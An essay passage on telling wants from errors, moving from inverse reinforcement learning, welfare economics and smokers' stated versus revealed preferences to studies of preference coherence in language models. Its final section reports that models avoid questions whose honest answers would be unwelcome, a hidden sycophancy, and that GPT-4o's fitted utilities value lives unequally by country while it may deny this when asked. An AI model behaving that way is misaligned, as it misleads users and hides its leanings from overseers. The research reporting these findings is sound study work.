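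Evolution might offer another starting point, since biases that look like mistakes today were perhaps sensible shortcuts for ancestors who had little time to think. If we knew the conditions they lived in, we could work out which planner evolution would have favoured. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for. People who use contraception, for instance, are not failing to get what they want. The mirror image is also hard to rule out this way, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted to starve and always failed would survive as well as one that wanted to eat, unless the extra reversal put it at a disadvantage.

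### Learning someone's errors from tasks with known goals

The most direct reply is to give people a goal and see how they pursue it. Suppose we ask the woman in the canteen to earn tokens by pulling one of two levers, only one of which gives tokens. If she pulls that lever, she isn't anti-rational about tokens. If she switches sides when we swap the levers, she isn't just pulling the left one out of habit. Once we know how her planner works, we can use that knowledge to infer what she wants for lunch.

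Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2019, using machine learning. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Mindermann and Armstrong thought a related method was promising. In that method, a program starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. This doesn't require a task with a known goal, but it assumes that people are closer to being rational than anti-rational.

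Even when an experimenter sets the goal, she has to assume that the participant has adopted it. A participant who secretly wanted to spoil the experiment but was bad at it would also earn the tokens. The experimenter must also assume that the participant uses the same planner in both tasks. Frey and colleagues found that people's results on different gambling tasks hardly agreed, so someone's errors with levers may tell us little about her errors in choosing lunch.

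Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a similar problem mathematically. In their model, a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results as she perceives them. Suppose one café serves a good lunch 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent. She recognises a good lunch 80 percent of the time and mistakes a bad lunch for a good one 20 percent of the time. Lunch will then seem good to her 74 percent of the time at the better café (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 50 percent at the other. A person who judged every lunch correctly, and whose cafés served good lunches 74 and 50 percent of the time, would choose in exactly the same way. Someone who sees only which café each person visits, and doesn't know how good the lunches are, can only guess which of the two misjudges them.

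An observer who can interfere with the lunches is more likely to detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts bad results from something she already thinks well of. An unbiased person will eventually give up on her favourite café if it keeps serving bad lunches. Someone with this bias who was confident enough in the café at the start will probably keep going back. Biechy and colleagues calculate a number of bad lunches sufficient to tell the two apart with any chosen reliability.

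The test doesn't work for every bias. A person who sometimes fails to notice a good lunch, but never mistakes a bad one for good, will react to the bad lunches just as an unbiased person does. The observer also needs to know how an unbiased person would learn and which lunches count as failures. Like Shah's method, the test can reveal how someone errs because the observer already knows something about what that person is trying to get.

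### Stating the normative assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need normative assumptions, which are premises, not drawn from observation alone, about which behaviour counts as error. They think people already share many of these, since we often agree about when someone has made a mistake. For example, we might assume that nobody wants agony for its own sake, or that regretting a purchase is some evidence that it was a mistake. Assumptions like these would exclude the mirror image and many of the other strange pairs. If we state them openly, people who reject our conclusions can see which premise to dispute.

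A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows why it can be difficult to separate wants from errors. We might want a machine to infer that a man doesn't really want coffee and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. But a machine might also infer that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by never trying it, since he would probably behave like someone who wanted more if he did. To reject the inference about heroin while accepting the one about coffee, we need a premise about which changes in a person's wants should count.

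Some engineers now leave part of this decision to a language model. Developers often train such models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and usually assume that everyone is equally rational about every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks each case for signs of bias and adjusts the assumed level of rationality. This improved what the system learned, even though the model detected bias imperfectly. The paper also describes a risk of paternalism, because the model may overrule what people explicitly said. The system still relies on normative assumptions, which now come from whatever the language model has learned to classify as bias.

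### Mistakes in welfare economics

Economists have a similar dispute about how to judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally relied on people's choices, but this is difficult if the choices are inconsistent. Many behavioural economists therefore try to work out what people would have chosen without their errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

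The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2007 and 2009. Roughly, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose another woman in the canteen takes whichever of the chocolate and the salad is at the front of the counter, and never takes the stale bread. By this test, the chocolate and the salad are both better for her than the bread, but neither is better than the other.

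Bernheim and Rangel also let economists set aside choices that people make under an identifiable error. If the chocolate carries a false "sugar-free" label whenever it is at the front, we can ignore those days. On the remaining days she took the salad, so the salad is better for her. Bernheim says the criterion respects choice directly and avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying objectives. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim 2016) proposes revised premises for welfare economics that are meant to hold despite the findings of behavioural research.

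The false label is an easy case because the woman had the wrong information. Without the label, only the position of the dishes changes from day to day. The salad is better for her if we decide that she errs when she takes chocolate just because she sees it first, but the chocolate is better if we decide that the error is taking salad for that reason. We can't tell from her choices which days to ignore, so we still have the problem of choosing a planner. Bernheim and Rangel's method also assumes that when people choose without error, their choice is evidence that the option is better for them. This assumption excludes the anti-rational planner without any evidence from behaviour.

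Infante and colleagues object that purifying someone's preferences treats her as if she had a perfectly rational agent inside her, and her psychology distorted that agent's consistent wishes when she chose. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. The woman in the canteen notices whichever dish is in front of her, and noticing things is part of how anyone chooses. If we subtract the effect of what she notices, we may not find a hidden ranking of chocolate and salad. The evidence that people construct their preferences supports this objection, at least for choices that shift so easily.

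Hausman published a comment on their paper, and in their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully share the approach they criticise. Other defenders of behavioural welfare economics say they can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. We can tell that the woman misread a label without supposing that she has a consistent ranking of every dish in the canteen.

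Thoma (2020) takes the objection seriously but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand it if economists rethink why people's choices should matter for measuring welfare. For example, an economist might respect the woman's choices because they are hers to make, rather than because they reveal a hidden ranking. The framework can then leave chocolate and salad unranked when there is no evidence that she was mistaken. This seems a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but it means the framework often gives no ranking in the cases where context matters most.

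Sugden has continued to defend the objection, for example in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. He thinks context may affect what people think matters in life as well as what they choose, so reflection might not uncover anything more stable. He would rather economists ask what opportunities people have than how well off their choices make them, because then they don't have to separate wants from errors.

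The canteen manager still has to put one dish at the front. The woman can reach both wherever they are, so her opportunities are much the same. Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't rank the dishes unless she has made an identifiable mistake. The manager could ask her which dish she would like to see first, although her answer might also depend on how he worded the question.

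## What to infer when words and actions disagree

Asking people what they want gives us evidence that we can't get by watching them, but their answers often conflict with what they do. Similar conflicts arise when companies ignore the values on their websites, or when language models choose one option after stating a preference for another. Suppose a smoker called Ruth tells her doctor that she wants to quit, then buys another pack on the way home. At least five explanations fit what she said and did, and different evidence would favour each.

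### Five explanations for a pack of cigarettes

Ruth's report may be wrong, either because she is telling the doctor what he wants to hear or because she is sincerely mistaken about herself. We would have reason to doubt the report if she talked about quitting only to people who disapprove of smoking, and gave a different answer in an anonymous survey. Secret attempts to quit would support it, because she couldn't be making them to impress anyone.

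The purchase may be an error. Perhaps she always buys cigarettes when she pays for petrol, and handed over the money before she thought about it. If so, small changes should be enough to stop her buying them, even if the price stays the same. She might fill up at a station without a shop, for example, or keep a note to herself in her purse. Regret that evening would also be some evidence of a mistake, but only if we accept the normative assumption that people tend to regret their mistakes and not their preferences.

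When a smoker says she wants to quit but buys another pack, the observer may be wrong about her beliefs or her circumstances. The pack may be for her husband. She may think that after thirty years of smoking the damage is done, or she may expect withdrawal to make her useless at work during an important week. We could tell her how much people gain by quitting late, or give her nicotine patches, and see whether she then stops.

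Ruth's words and her purchase may also reflect different preferences. She can prefer a life without cigarettes to a life with them and still prefer one more cigarette this evening to none. To check this, we should compare what she says about this evening with what she does this evening, and what she says about the next ten years with what she does over those years. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported a comparison of this kind in 1979. Women's general attitude to birth control hardly correlated with whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years (0.08). The correlation was higher for their attitude to the pill (0.32), and much higher for their attitude to using it during those two years (0.57). Much of the apparent gap between attitude and behaviour came from asking too general a question.

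Finally, Ruth may be in conflict, or she may have changed her mind. We could ask her again at the till to find out which. If she says she no longer cares about quitting, she has changed her mind since she saw the doctor, at least for now. If she says she shouldn't be doing this and pays anyway, she wants two incompatible things. People in conflict sometimes also try to prevent their own later choices, for instance by leaving their money at home or asking the shopkeeper not to serve them.

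Several of these explanations can be true at once, but her doctor needs to know which matters most. A reminder won't help if she doesn't want to quit, and a lecture on lung disease won't help if she already knows the facts but can't face the first week of quitting.

### Whether people can report their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known argument for distrusting reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. The share who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent. None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

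Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. In some of their experiments, people who had only heard a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2017), in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, describes a 1972 study in which Paul Slovic and colleagues asked stockbrokers how much weight they gave to various factors in picking stocks. The brokers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the factors' actual influence on their picks. But Cunningham warns that much of the research on unconscious influences is fragile. Some results are hard to replicate, and in other cases people turned out to know more about what had influenced them when researchers asked in a different way. People may also know something without being able to put it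 into words.

These studies are mostly about why people chose something, whereas Ruth told her doctor what she wants. If she says she smokes because her job is stressful, we should doubt that more than her statement that she wants to stop.

Research on choice blindness is a more direct challenge, because it tests whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of these cases he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

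The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including people who said afterwards that they had spotted something raised the total to no more than 26 percent. Participants noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been their reason for choosing the other one. A few explanations still reflected the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

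The stakes of these choices were low, and many participants had only two or five seconds to make them. Ruth may have been thinking about quitting for years, so the experiment gives us little reason to think that she would defend smoking if told she had chosen it. It does suggest that we shouldn't give much weight to how fluently she explains herself, because people can give a sincere and detailed reason for a preference they had not expressed a minute earlier.

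### Hypothetical and real payments

Economists have studied a simpler way words can mislead by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. In a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 experimental studies, John List and Craig Gallet found that hypothetical values were on average about three times as high as real ones. The exaggeration was smaller for private goods, which people buy for themselves, than for public goods such as a protected forest. It was also smaller when people said what they would pay for a good than when they said what they would accept to give it up.

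If Ruth said she would pay $300 for a course to help her quit, we might therefore expect her to pay about $100. But the size of the exaggeration varies widely. James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies in 2005 and found that the ratio of stated to actual payments had an average of 2.6 but a median of only 1.35. A few studies with very large exaggerations pulled up the average. In a typical study, someone who said $135 would have paid about $100.

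People may exaggerate because they don't have to pay what they say they would, and a high answer may please the person asking. They also don't have to think about what else they would do with the money, so the hypothetical question is less like the real one than it looks. Neither explanation implies that they don't want the thing at all. Dividing every answer by the same factor would recover the right values only if everyone exaggerated everything by that factor. But people exaggerate more about forests than about things they buy for themselves, so their answers can also rank the two in the wrong order.

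Real payments are also an imperfect standard. In the anchoring experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the prices people offered depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, even though they might have to spend their own money. The prospect of paying gives people a reason to be honest and careful, but it doesn't guarantee that they had a settled preference to report.

### Intentions that people don't carry out

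We would make different mistakes if we ignored what people say and went only by what they do. In a 2002 review of studies of health behaviour, such as exercise and cancer screening, Paschal Sheeran found that typically 53 percent of people who intended to act did so, compared with 7 percent of those who didn't intend to. So we can learn a good deal about what people will do from their stated intentions, although nearly half of those who intended to act didn't.

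Suppose 100 people intend to go for a screening and 100 don't. At these rates, 47 of the first group and 93 of the second will stay away. About a third of these 140 people meant to go, but an observer who recorded only attendance would conclude that all of them were uninterested.

People who intend to act may differ from others in some other way that makes them more likely to act. To test this, Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, for instance by persuading them. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So changing people's intentions does seem to change their behaviour, but only by about half as much.

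Some of the loss probably comes from forgetting and missed opportunities. In another 2006 meta-analysis, covering 94 tests, Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had also decided when and where to act. Choosing a time and place doesn't give people a new reason to go to a screening, so it should make little difference to those who never wanted to go. The effect may be inflated, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

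*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American smokers had made a serious attempt to stop in 1993–94, but only 5.7 percent had abstained for a month. Knowing only which people still smoked would therefore tell an observer almost nothing about which of them had tried to stop.

### Smokers who bet against themselves

Giné and colleagues looked for actions that would show whether smokers wanted to quit. They worked with a bank on Mindanao in the Philippines, whose marketers approached people smoking in the street and offered a randomly chosen group of them a commitment contract. A smoker who signed opened a savings account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. She could add to it, and a bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits, but she couldn't withdraw anything for six months. She was then due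 to take a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back without interest. If she failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

Signing this contract is hard to explain as the result of a single, stable preference about smoking. Someone who simply preferred to smoke would expect to lose her deposit, and someone who simply preferred not to could stop without risking any money. The contract is useful to someone who now wants to quit but expects to be tempted later, because it makes giving in more expensive.

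Eleven percent of the smokers who received the offer signed. They ended up risking an average of 550 pesos, which Giné and colleagues estimate was about a fifth of a month's income. A year after the offer, the researchers gave everyone a surprise test with no money at stake. Between 8.9 and 14.7 percent of a control group passed, and the smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass. The figures depend on what one assumes about people who refused the test or couldn't be found.

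This is a large effect if it came entirely from the 11 percent who signed. An average of 3.4 points across everyone who received the offer would then mean about 31 points among the signers (3.4/0.11). Only 34 percent of the signers had quit by the six-month test, so the lower estimate implies that nearly all of them succeeded because of the contract. The higher estimate would mean 52 points, which is possible only if some signers quit after the test or if the offer also influenced people who didn't sign. The lower estimate therefore seems more believable. Two of the researchers also had links to stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online. Karlan was its president and Zinman an adviser. They disclosed this, and the random assignment gives some protection against bias.

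Before the experiment, the signers bought cigarettes like everyone else, and an observer might have concluded that they were happy to smoke. Some of the 89 percent who didn't sign may have had no wish to quit, but others may have distrusted the bank or doubted that they could pass, so not signing doesn't show that someone was happy to smoke. We also can't be sure that every signer wanted to quit. The weekly visits brought social pressure, and the signers who went on to fail had deposited less, perhaps because they mainly wanted to look as if they were trying, or perhaps because they could tell that they were failing.

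### Addiction as an unusual preference

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that we should usually believe the actions. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he builds on the work of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz and distinguishes between what people can do and what they want to do. Influenza reduces what someone can do, whereas alcoholism, in Caplan's view, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, including work and family. Few alcoholics admit to this preference, but he points out that expressing regret is an excellent way to avoid blame and punishment. He extends this view to much of what psychiatrists call mental illness. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, he explains that he is only claiming that strange preferences usually explain strange behaviour better than illness does, not that mental illness is a false category.

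Caplan distinguishes preferences from constraints with what he calls the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a threat would make someone behave differently, she was already able to do so. No threat will make a paralysed man walk, but a drinker would put down his glass if someone pointed a gun at him. Caplan adds that much milder incentives often work. People buy fewer hard drugs when the price rises, and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop for a moderate payment.

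This evidence suggests that "I can't stop" is often an exaggeration, but it less clearly supports Caplan's account of what drinkers want. Consider a man who keeps drinking as it destroys his marriage but stops for a moderate payment. If his choices simply reflected how he ranks things, he would value the payment more than his marriage. A likelier explanation is that the payment is certain and comes soon, whereas his marriage breaks down slowly. If so, the timing of a reward affects what he does, and we can't infer from his drinking alone how he ranks alcohol and his family.

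The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) that Caplan's test proves too much. He points out that someone with shingles could stop scratching if her life depended on it, and someone with a migraine could sit in a bright, noisy room. Caplan's test would therefore classify shingles as a preference for scratching. Caplan says that physical illness also reduces what people can do, such as how much they can lift when they have the flu. Alexander replies that this is not what bothers people about the flu.

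### Goals and urges

Alexander would rather divide preferences into goals, which a person wants to have, and urges, which she would prefer not to have. This is close to Lewis's idea that we value what we desire to desire. Alexander imagines a machine that gives a man the urge to slap himself. The man doesn't enjoy slapping himself or think it reasonable, but he does it all day and loses his job and his friends. Hardly anyone would say he is getting what he wants.

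To explain why people give in to urges, Alexander borrows a model from research on lampreys, in which parts of the brain put forward competing plans and the strongest wins. Suppose a drinker's goal of looking after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug reduces the urge to 180. New friends at Alcoholics Anonymous, his boss's threat to fire him, a $20,000 stake on staying sober and a book about self-control each add 20 to the goal, and a therapist adds 10. The goal now wins by 190 to 180, so he stops drinking. Some months later, a friend's death raises the urge to 200. He also gives up the meetings, which reduces the goal to 170, and he drinks again.

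The model shows how someone could go from drinking to sobriety and back without changing his mind about what matters to him, though Alexander invented the numbers and doesn't claim that the model is literally true of people. On this model, we can infer from a drink which motive was stronger at the time, and Caplan's gun simply adds a very strong motive on one side.

In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (2020), Caplan accepts that people often wish they had different preferences, but denies that this makes their actual preferences a disease. He suspects most gay teenagers would take a pill to remove their same-sex attraction, and asks whether that would show they were sick. Alexander concedes that his own distinction doesn't define disease. A person of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a model doesn't endorse her hunger, but her hunger isn't an illness. He had also written that it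 may be impossible to classify mental disorders without making political judgements. Caplan later asked whether this meant Alexander secretly agreed with him, and Alexander denied it in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*.

It is harder to tell what the teenagers want. A boy who would take the pill while living among people who condemn him might refuse it after moving somewhere more tolerant. If so, his wish to change came from fear of disapproval, and we would be wrong to treat his attraction as an intrusion on his real values. Likewise, if Ruth would still want to quit among people who didn't mind her smoking, we have more reason to count quitting as one of her goals.

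Caplan also argues that if people were divided against themselves, stickK would be a giant of the technology industry, not a tiny company. The experiment in the Philippines gives this some support, since most smokers turned the contract down. But few smokers take up other help either. Giné and colleagues compare the 11 percent who accepted the contract with the 17 percent of American smokers who had used nicotine replacement in the past year. Alexander had already offered a reply to Caplan's argument in 2009, that whatever stops people from acting on their goals may also stop them from signing up for a contract.

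### Whether to side with the conscious mind

Alexander made that reply in a footnote to *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), an earlier essay about akrasia (acting against one's own judgement). The essay contrasts two theories. On the "Naive Theory", a drinker really wants to stop, but his unconscious mind takes over his actions. On the "Cynic's Theory", he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind makes him believe he wants to stop so that he can convince other people. Alexander rejects the idea that such people are consciously lying. He says he has tried methods for overcoming procrastination without telling anyone, and sincerely believes he would rather study than browse the internet.

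Alexander argues that once the cynic accepts that the drinker is sincere, the two theories no longer differ on the facts. In both, the conscious mind produces the words and the unconscious mind produces the actions. The only difference is which preference to call real. He gives the example of a wealthy woman who campaigns for higher taxes to protect the environment but can't bring herself to give up her large car. People will judge her very differently depending on whether they think her real preference is the one she acts on or the one she campaigns for.

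Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, hold moral views and have experiences, and he doubts that the unconscious can do any of this. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asks why it couldn't. He notes that Alexander's evidence that his conscious mind is superior consists of what that mind believes. Hanson would like people to look for a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves rather than side with either one.

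Alexander replies that one could dismiss any belief this way, including the belief that creationists are wrong about evolution. He says that he avoids haunted houses although he knows there are no ghosts, and that his obsessive-compulsive disorder makes him feel he must close a door eighty-two times. He sees no more reason to respect such impulses than to obey a computer program that happened to run in his head.

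His examples are good reasons to reject those impulses, but they don't show that a person's conscious opinions are always the better guide. An ambitious woman's exhaustion may be a sign that her plan to work every weekend is a bad one, long before she admits it. Hanson's proposal has a different problem, which is that someone has to decide what counts as a fair compromise. If Ruth consciously sets the terms for both sides, she may favour her conscious opinions, and we have no obvious way to find out what the other side would accept.

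### Huckleberry Finn

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the example of Huckleberry Finn to argue that a person's actions can be better than the principles he endorses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft from the owner. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when two men looking for runaway slaves ask him who is on the raft, he tells them it is a white man. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames himself for being weak.

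By Alexander's definitions, Huck's goal is to return Jim to his owner, and Huck's reluctance is an urge he would rather not have. The rule of siding with what a person endorses would therefore favour sending Jim back to slavery. Watson's account leads to a similar result because it bases a person's values on what he judges best.

Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition for attributing wants, argued in 1974 that Huck was torn between a bad morality and natural sympathy, and that all of Huck's arguments supported the bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck acts on more than a feeling. On the raft, Huck has talked with Jim about his hopes and fears and has come to see him as a person like himself. Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong, but he responds to the fact that makes it wrong. She thinks he deserves praise for this, which he would not deserve if he had spared Jim only because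 he was squeamish.

A defender of Alexander could say that we should go by what Huck would endorse if he thought more carefully and knew more. He might well give up his belief in slavery and keep his loyalty to Jim. This reply seems reasonable, but it means we can't find out what Huck values just by asking him. We have to predict what he would say after reflection he hasn't done, and his actions may be the best evidence we have.

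Huck's other actions also suggest that the lie was more than a passing impulse. He apologises to Jim after playing a cruel trick on him. Later he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, then tears it up, even though he believes he will go to hell for doing so. These episodes have little in common except Huck's concern for Jim, so Bennett's condition gives us a reason to attribute that concern to him.

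However, the same condition would lead us to attribute a lasting desire for cigarettes to Ruth, who may walk to the shop in the rain, borrow from colleagues and keep a spare pack in a drawer. We need a further difference between Huck and Ruth to treat his concern as one of his values and her desire as a craving. Arpaly would answer that Huck is responding to a good reason, namely that Jim is a person. If we accept this answer, we are judging which reasons are good as well as observing what Huck and Ruth say and do.

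## Language models as a test of stable preferences

We know Ruth and Huck only through a few remarks and a few actions. Researchers can collect far more evidence about a language model, a program trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as a helpful assistant. But this evidence is hard to interpret. A model will answer almost any question about its preferences, so an answer alone is weak evidence that it has them. It will also answer as a nurse, a pirate or a senator if someone asks it to, and then it isn't clear whose preferences the answers describe.

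Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can question a model thousands of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of its earlier answers. The students in the anchoring experiments may have seemed consistent because they remembered their first prices and stuck to them. If a model gives consistent answers in separate conversations, memory of its earlier answers can't explain the consistency.

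### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair twenty times, ten times in each order, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

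They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the parrot averages 0.5, a coffee mug averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.125. The model should then choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent of the time.

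We can fit a utility function to any choices by describing the options finely enough, so a better test is how well the function predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a function for GPT-4o using about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of options, and it predicted 92.0 percent of the choices in other pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. More capable models were more predictable and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25 percent, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs are cyclic.

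These results show that a model's answers largely follow one ranking. To test whether the ranking also guides other behaviour, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

The same utilities imply some disturbing exchange rates between lives. On these estimates, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. The researchers modelled the utility of N lives in a country as a ln N + b, fitting a and b separately for each country. Under this formula, small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. If a is 0.2 for two countries, a difference of only 0.46 in b makes one life in one country worth ten in the other, because e^(0.46/0.2) is about 10. The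 order in which a model ranks the countries may therefore be more reliable than the rates, just as the order of the students' prices for wine was more reliable than the prices themselves.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

If values extend to new cases, we should be able to predict what a model will choose when we improve one of the options. Someone who prefers a generator to a coffee mug should, except in unusual circumstances, also choose a better generator over the mug. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models do this. They turned outcomes from the earlier list into ladders of seven versions each, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might run from a poor generator to an excellent one.

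Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people reviewed them. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then checked them, and the researchers kept 100 of 146. For each of these, GPT-5.5 could put all seven versions in the intended order after the researchers had shuffled them. The check on whether each step changed only the intended property was weaker. Only 9 ladders clearly passed and 22 clearly failed, and the researchers did not exclude the other 115 on this ground. Some steps may therefore have changed something else that a model could reasonably care about.

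The researchers compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, which came to about 420,000 questions for each model. For each ladder and each comparison outcome, they calculated how often the model chose each of the seven versions. The resulting curve is strictly monotonic, in their terms, if the rate never falls as the versions get better:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A model's score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. The test is strict because a single drop fails the whole curve, and one changed answer in twenty can lower a rate from 50 to 45 percent. If a model had a 95 percent chance of avoiding a drop at each of six independent steps, only about 74 percent (0.95⁶) of its curves would pass.

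The test is also lenient in allowing the rates to stay level. A model that prefers even the worst generator to the mug has a rate of 100 percent at all seven steps and passes, as it should. But a model that always answers "A" also passes, because half the questions reverse the order of the options, which gives it a rate of 50 percent at every step.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with reasoning, where the model works through the question before it answers, and without it. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

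| Model | Monotonic, no reasoning (%) | Monotonic, reasoning (%) | Clear rise, no reasoning (%) | Clear rise, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

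Nano and Mini are smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Mini was more coherent than the full model in both settings, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but three sizes from one family are too few to test this.

They also conclude that reasoning matters more than size. The GPT-5.4 results fit this conclusion, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves that clearly rose, so some of the improvement may come from curves that became flat. A flat curve could mean that the model had a firm preference or that it was ignoring the difference between versions.

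When GPT-5.4 compared two versions directly, it picked the better one about 99 percent of the time, so the failures don't show that the models misunderstood the ladders. Its choices also weren't close to random. Under the independence assumption above, a score of 58.6 percent corresponds to avoiding a drop at about 91 percent of steps.

Scores also varied by subject. They were low for personal freedom and religion and high for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only three ladders concerned personal freedom, one concerned religion and four concerned life and species.

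### Choosing a task and having to start it

A model that chooses a generator never receives one, so its choice lacks that consequence. To study choices with consequences, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to write "A" or "B" on the first line and then answer the question or start the task they had picked.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 20 or 40 words in alphabetical order. The tedious tasks were sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones were writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors and making up joke meanings for acronyms. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same length of output. The difference was larger in more capable models.

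Wang and colleagues call this aversion to tedium. They doubt that developers intended it, since many customers want machines to do tedious work. However, unlike the creative tasks, all three tedious ones have right answers. A model that chose the shorter list to reduce its chance of making a mistake would behave the same way. The researchers could separate these explanations with a boring task that has no wrong answers, such as writing the same kind of sentence again and again.

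In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came mostly from Quora, and each model also labelled them, for example by how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. All 20 models avoided questions with unwelcome answers. The average effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. All else equal, this means a model would choose a baseline question over one rated high for unwelcome truth about 86 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which a model avoids a subject instead of flattering the user. They acknowledge that the labels may stand in for some other feature. For instance, questions with unwelcome answers may be harder to answer well.

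The models also had a strong preference for what the researchers call leisure. When allowed to write anything, they mostly produced contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and attention. The researchers turned some of this free writing into questions that called for similar answers, and nearly every model preferred these questions to every other kind. But a program that predicts text may simply be more likely to pick a question whose answer resembles what it would have written anyway. A revealed preference theorist would count that tendency as a preference, while a mentalist would want to know whether anything in the model ranks one kind of writing above another.

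A mentalist could also ask what a model loses by choosing a long task. A person who agrees to sort 160 words gives up time she could have spent on something else and may get bored. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the amount of text a model produced, and they admit that this may not capture effort for a model, if there is such a thing. Their design does show that a model's choice controls what it does next, unlike an answer about a parrot.

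### Why the tests of coherence disagree

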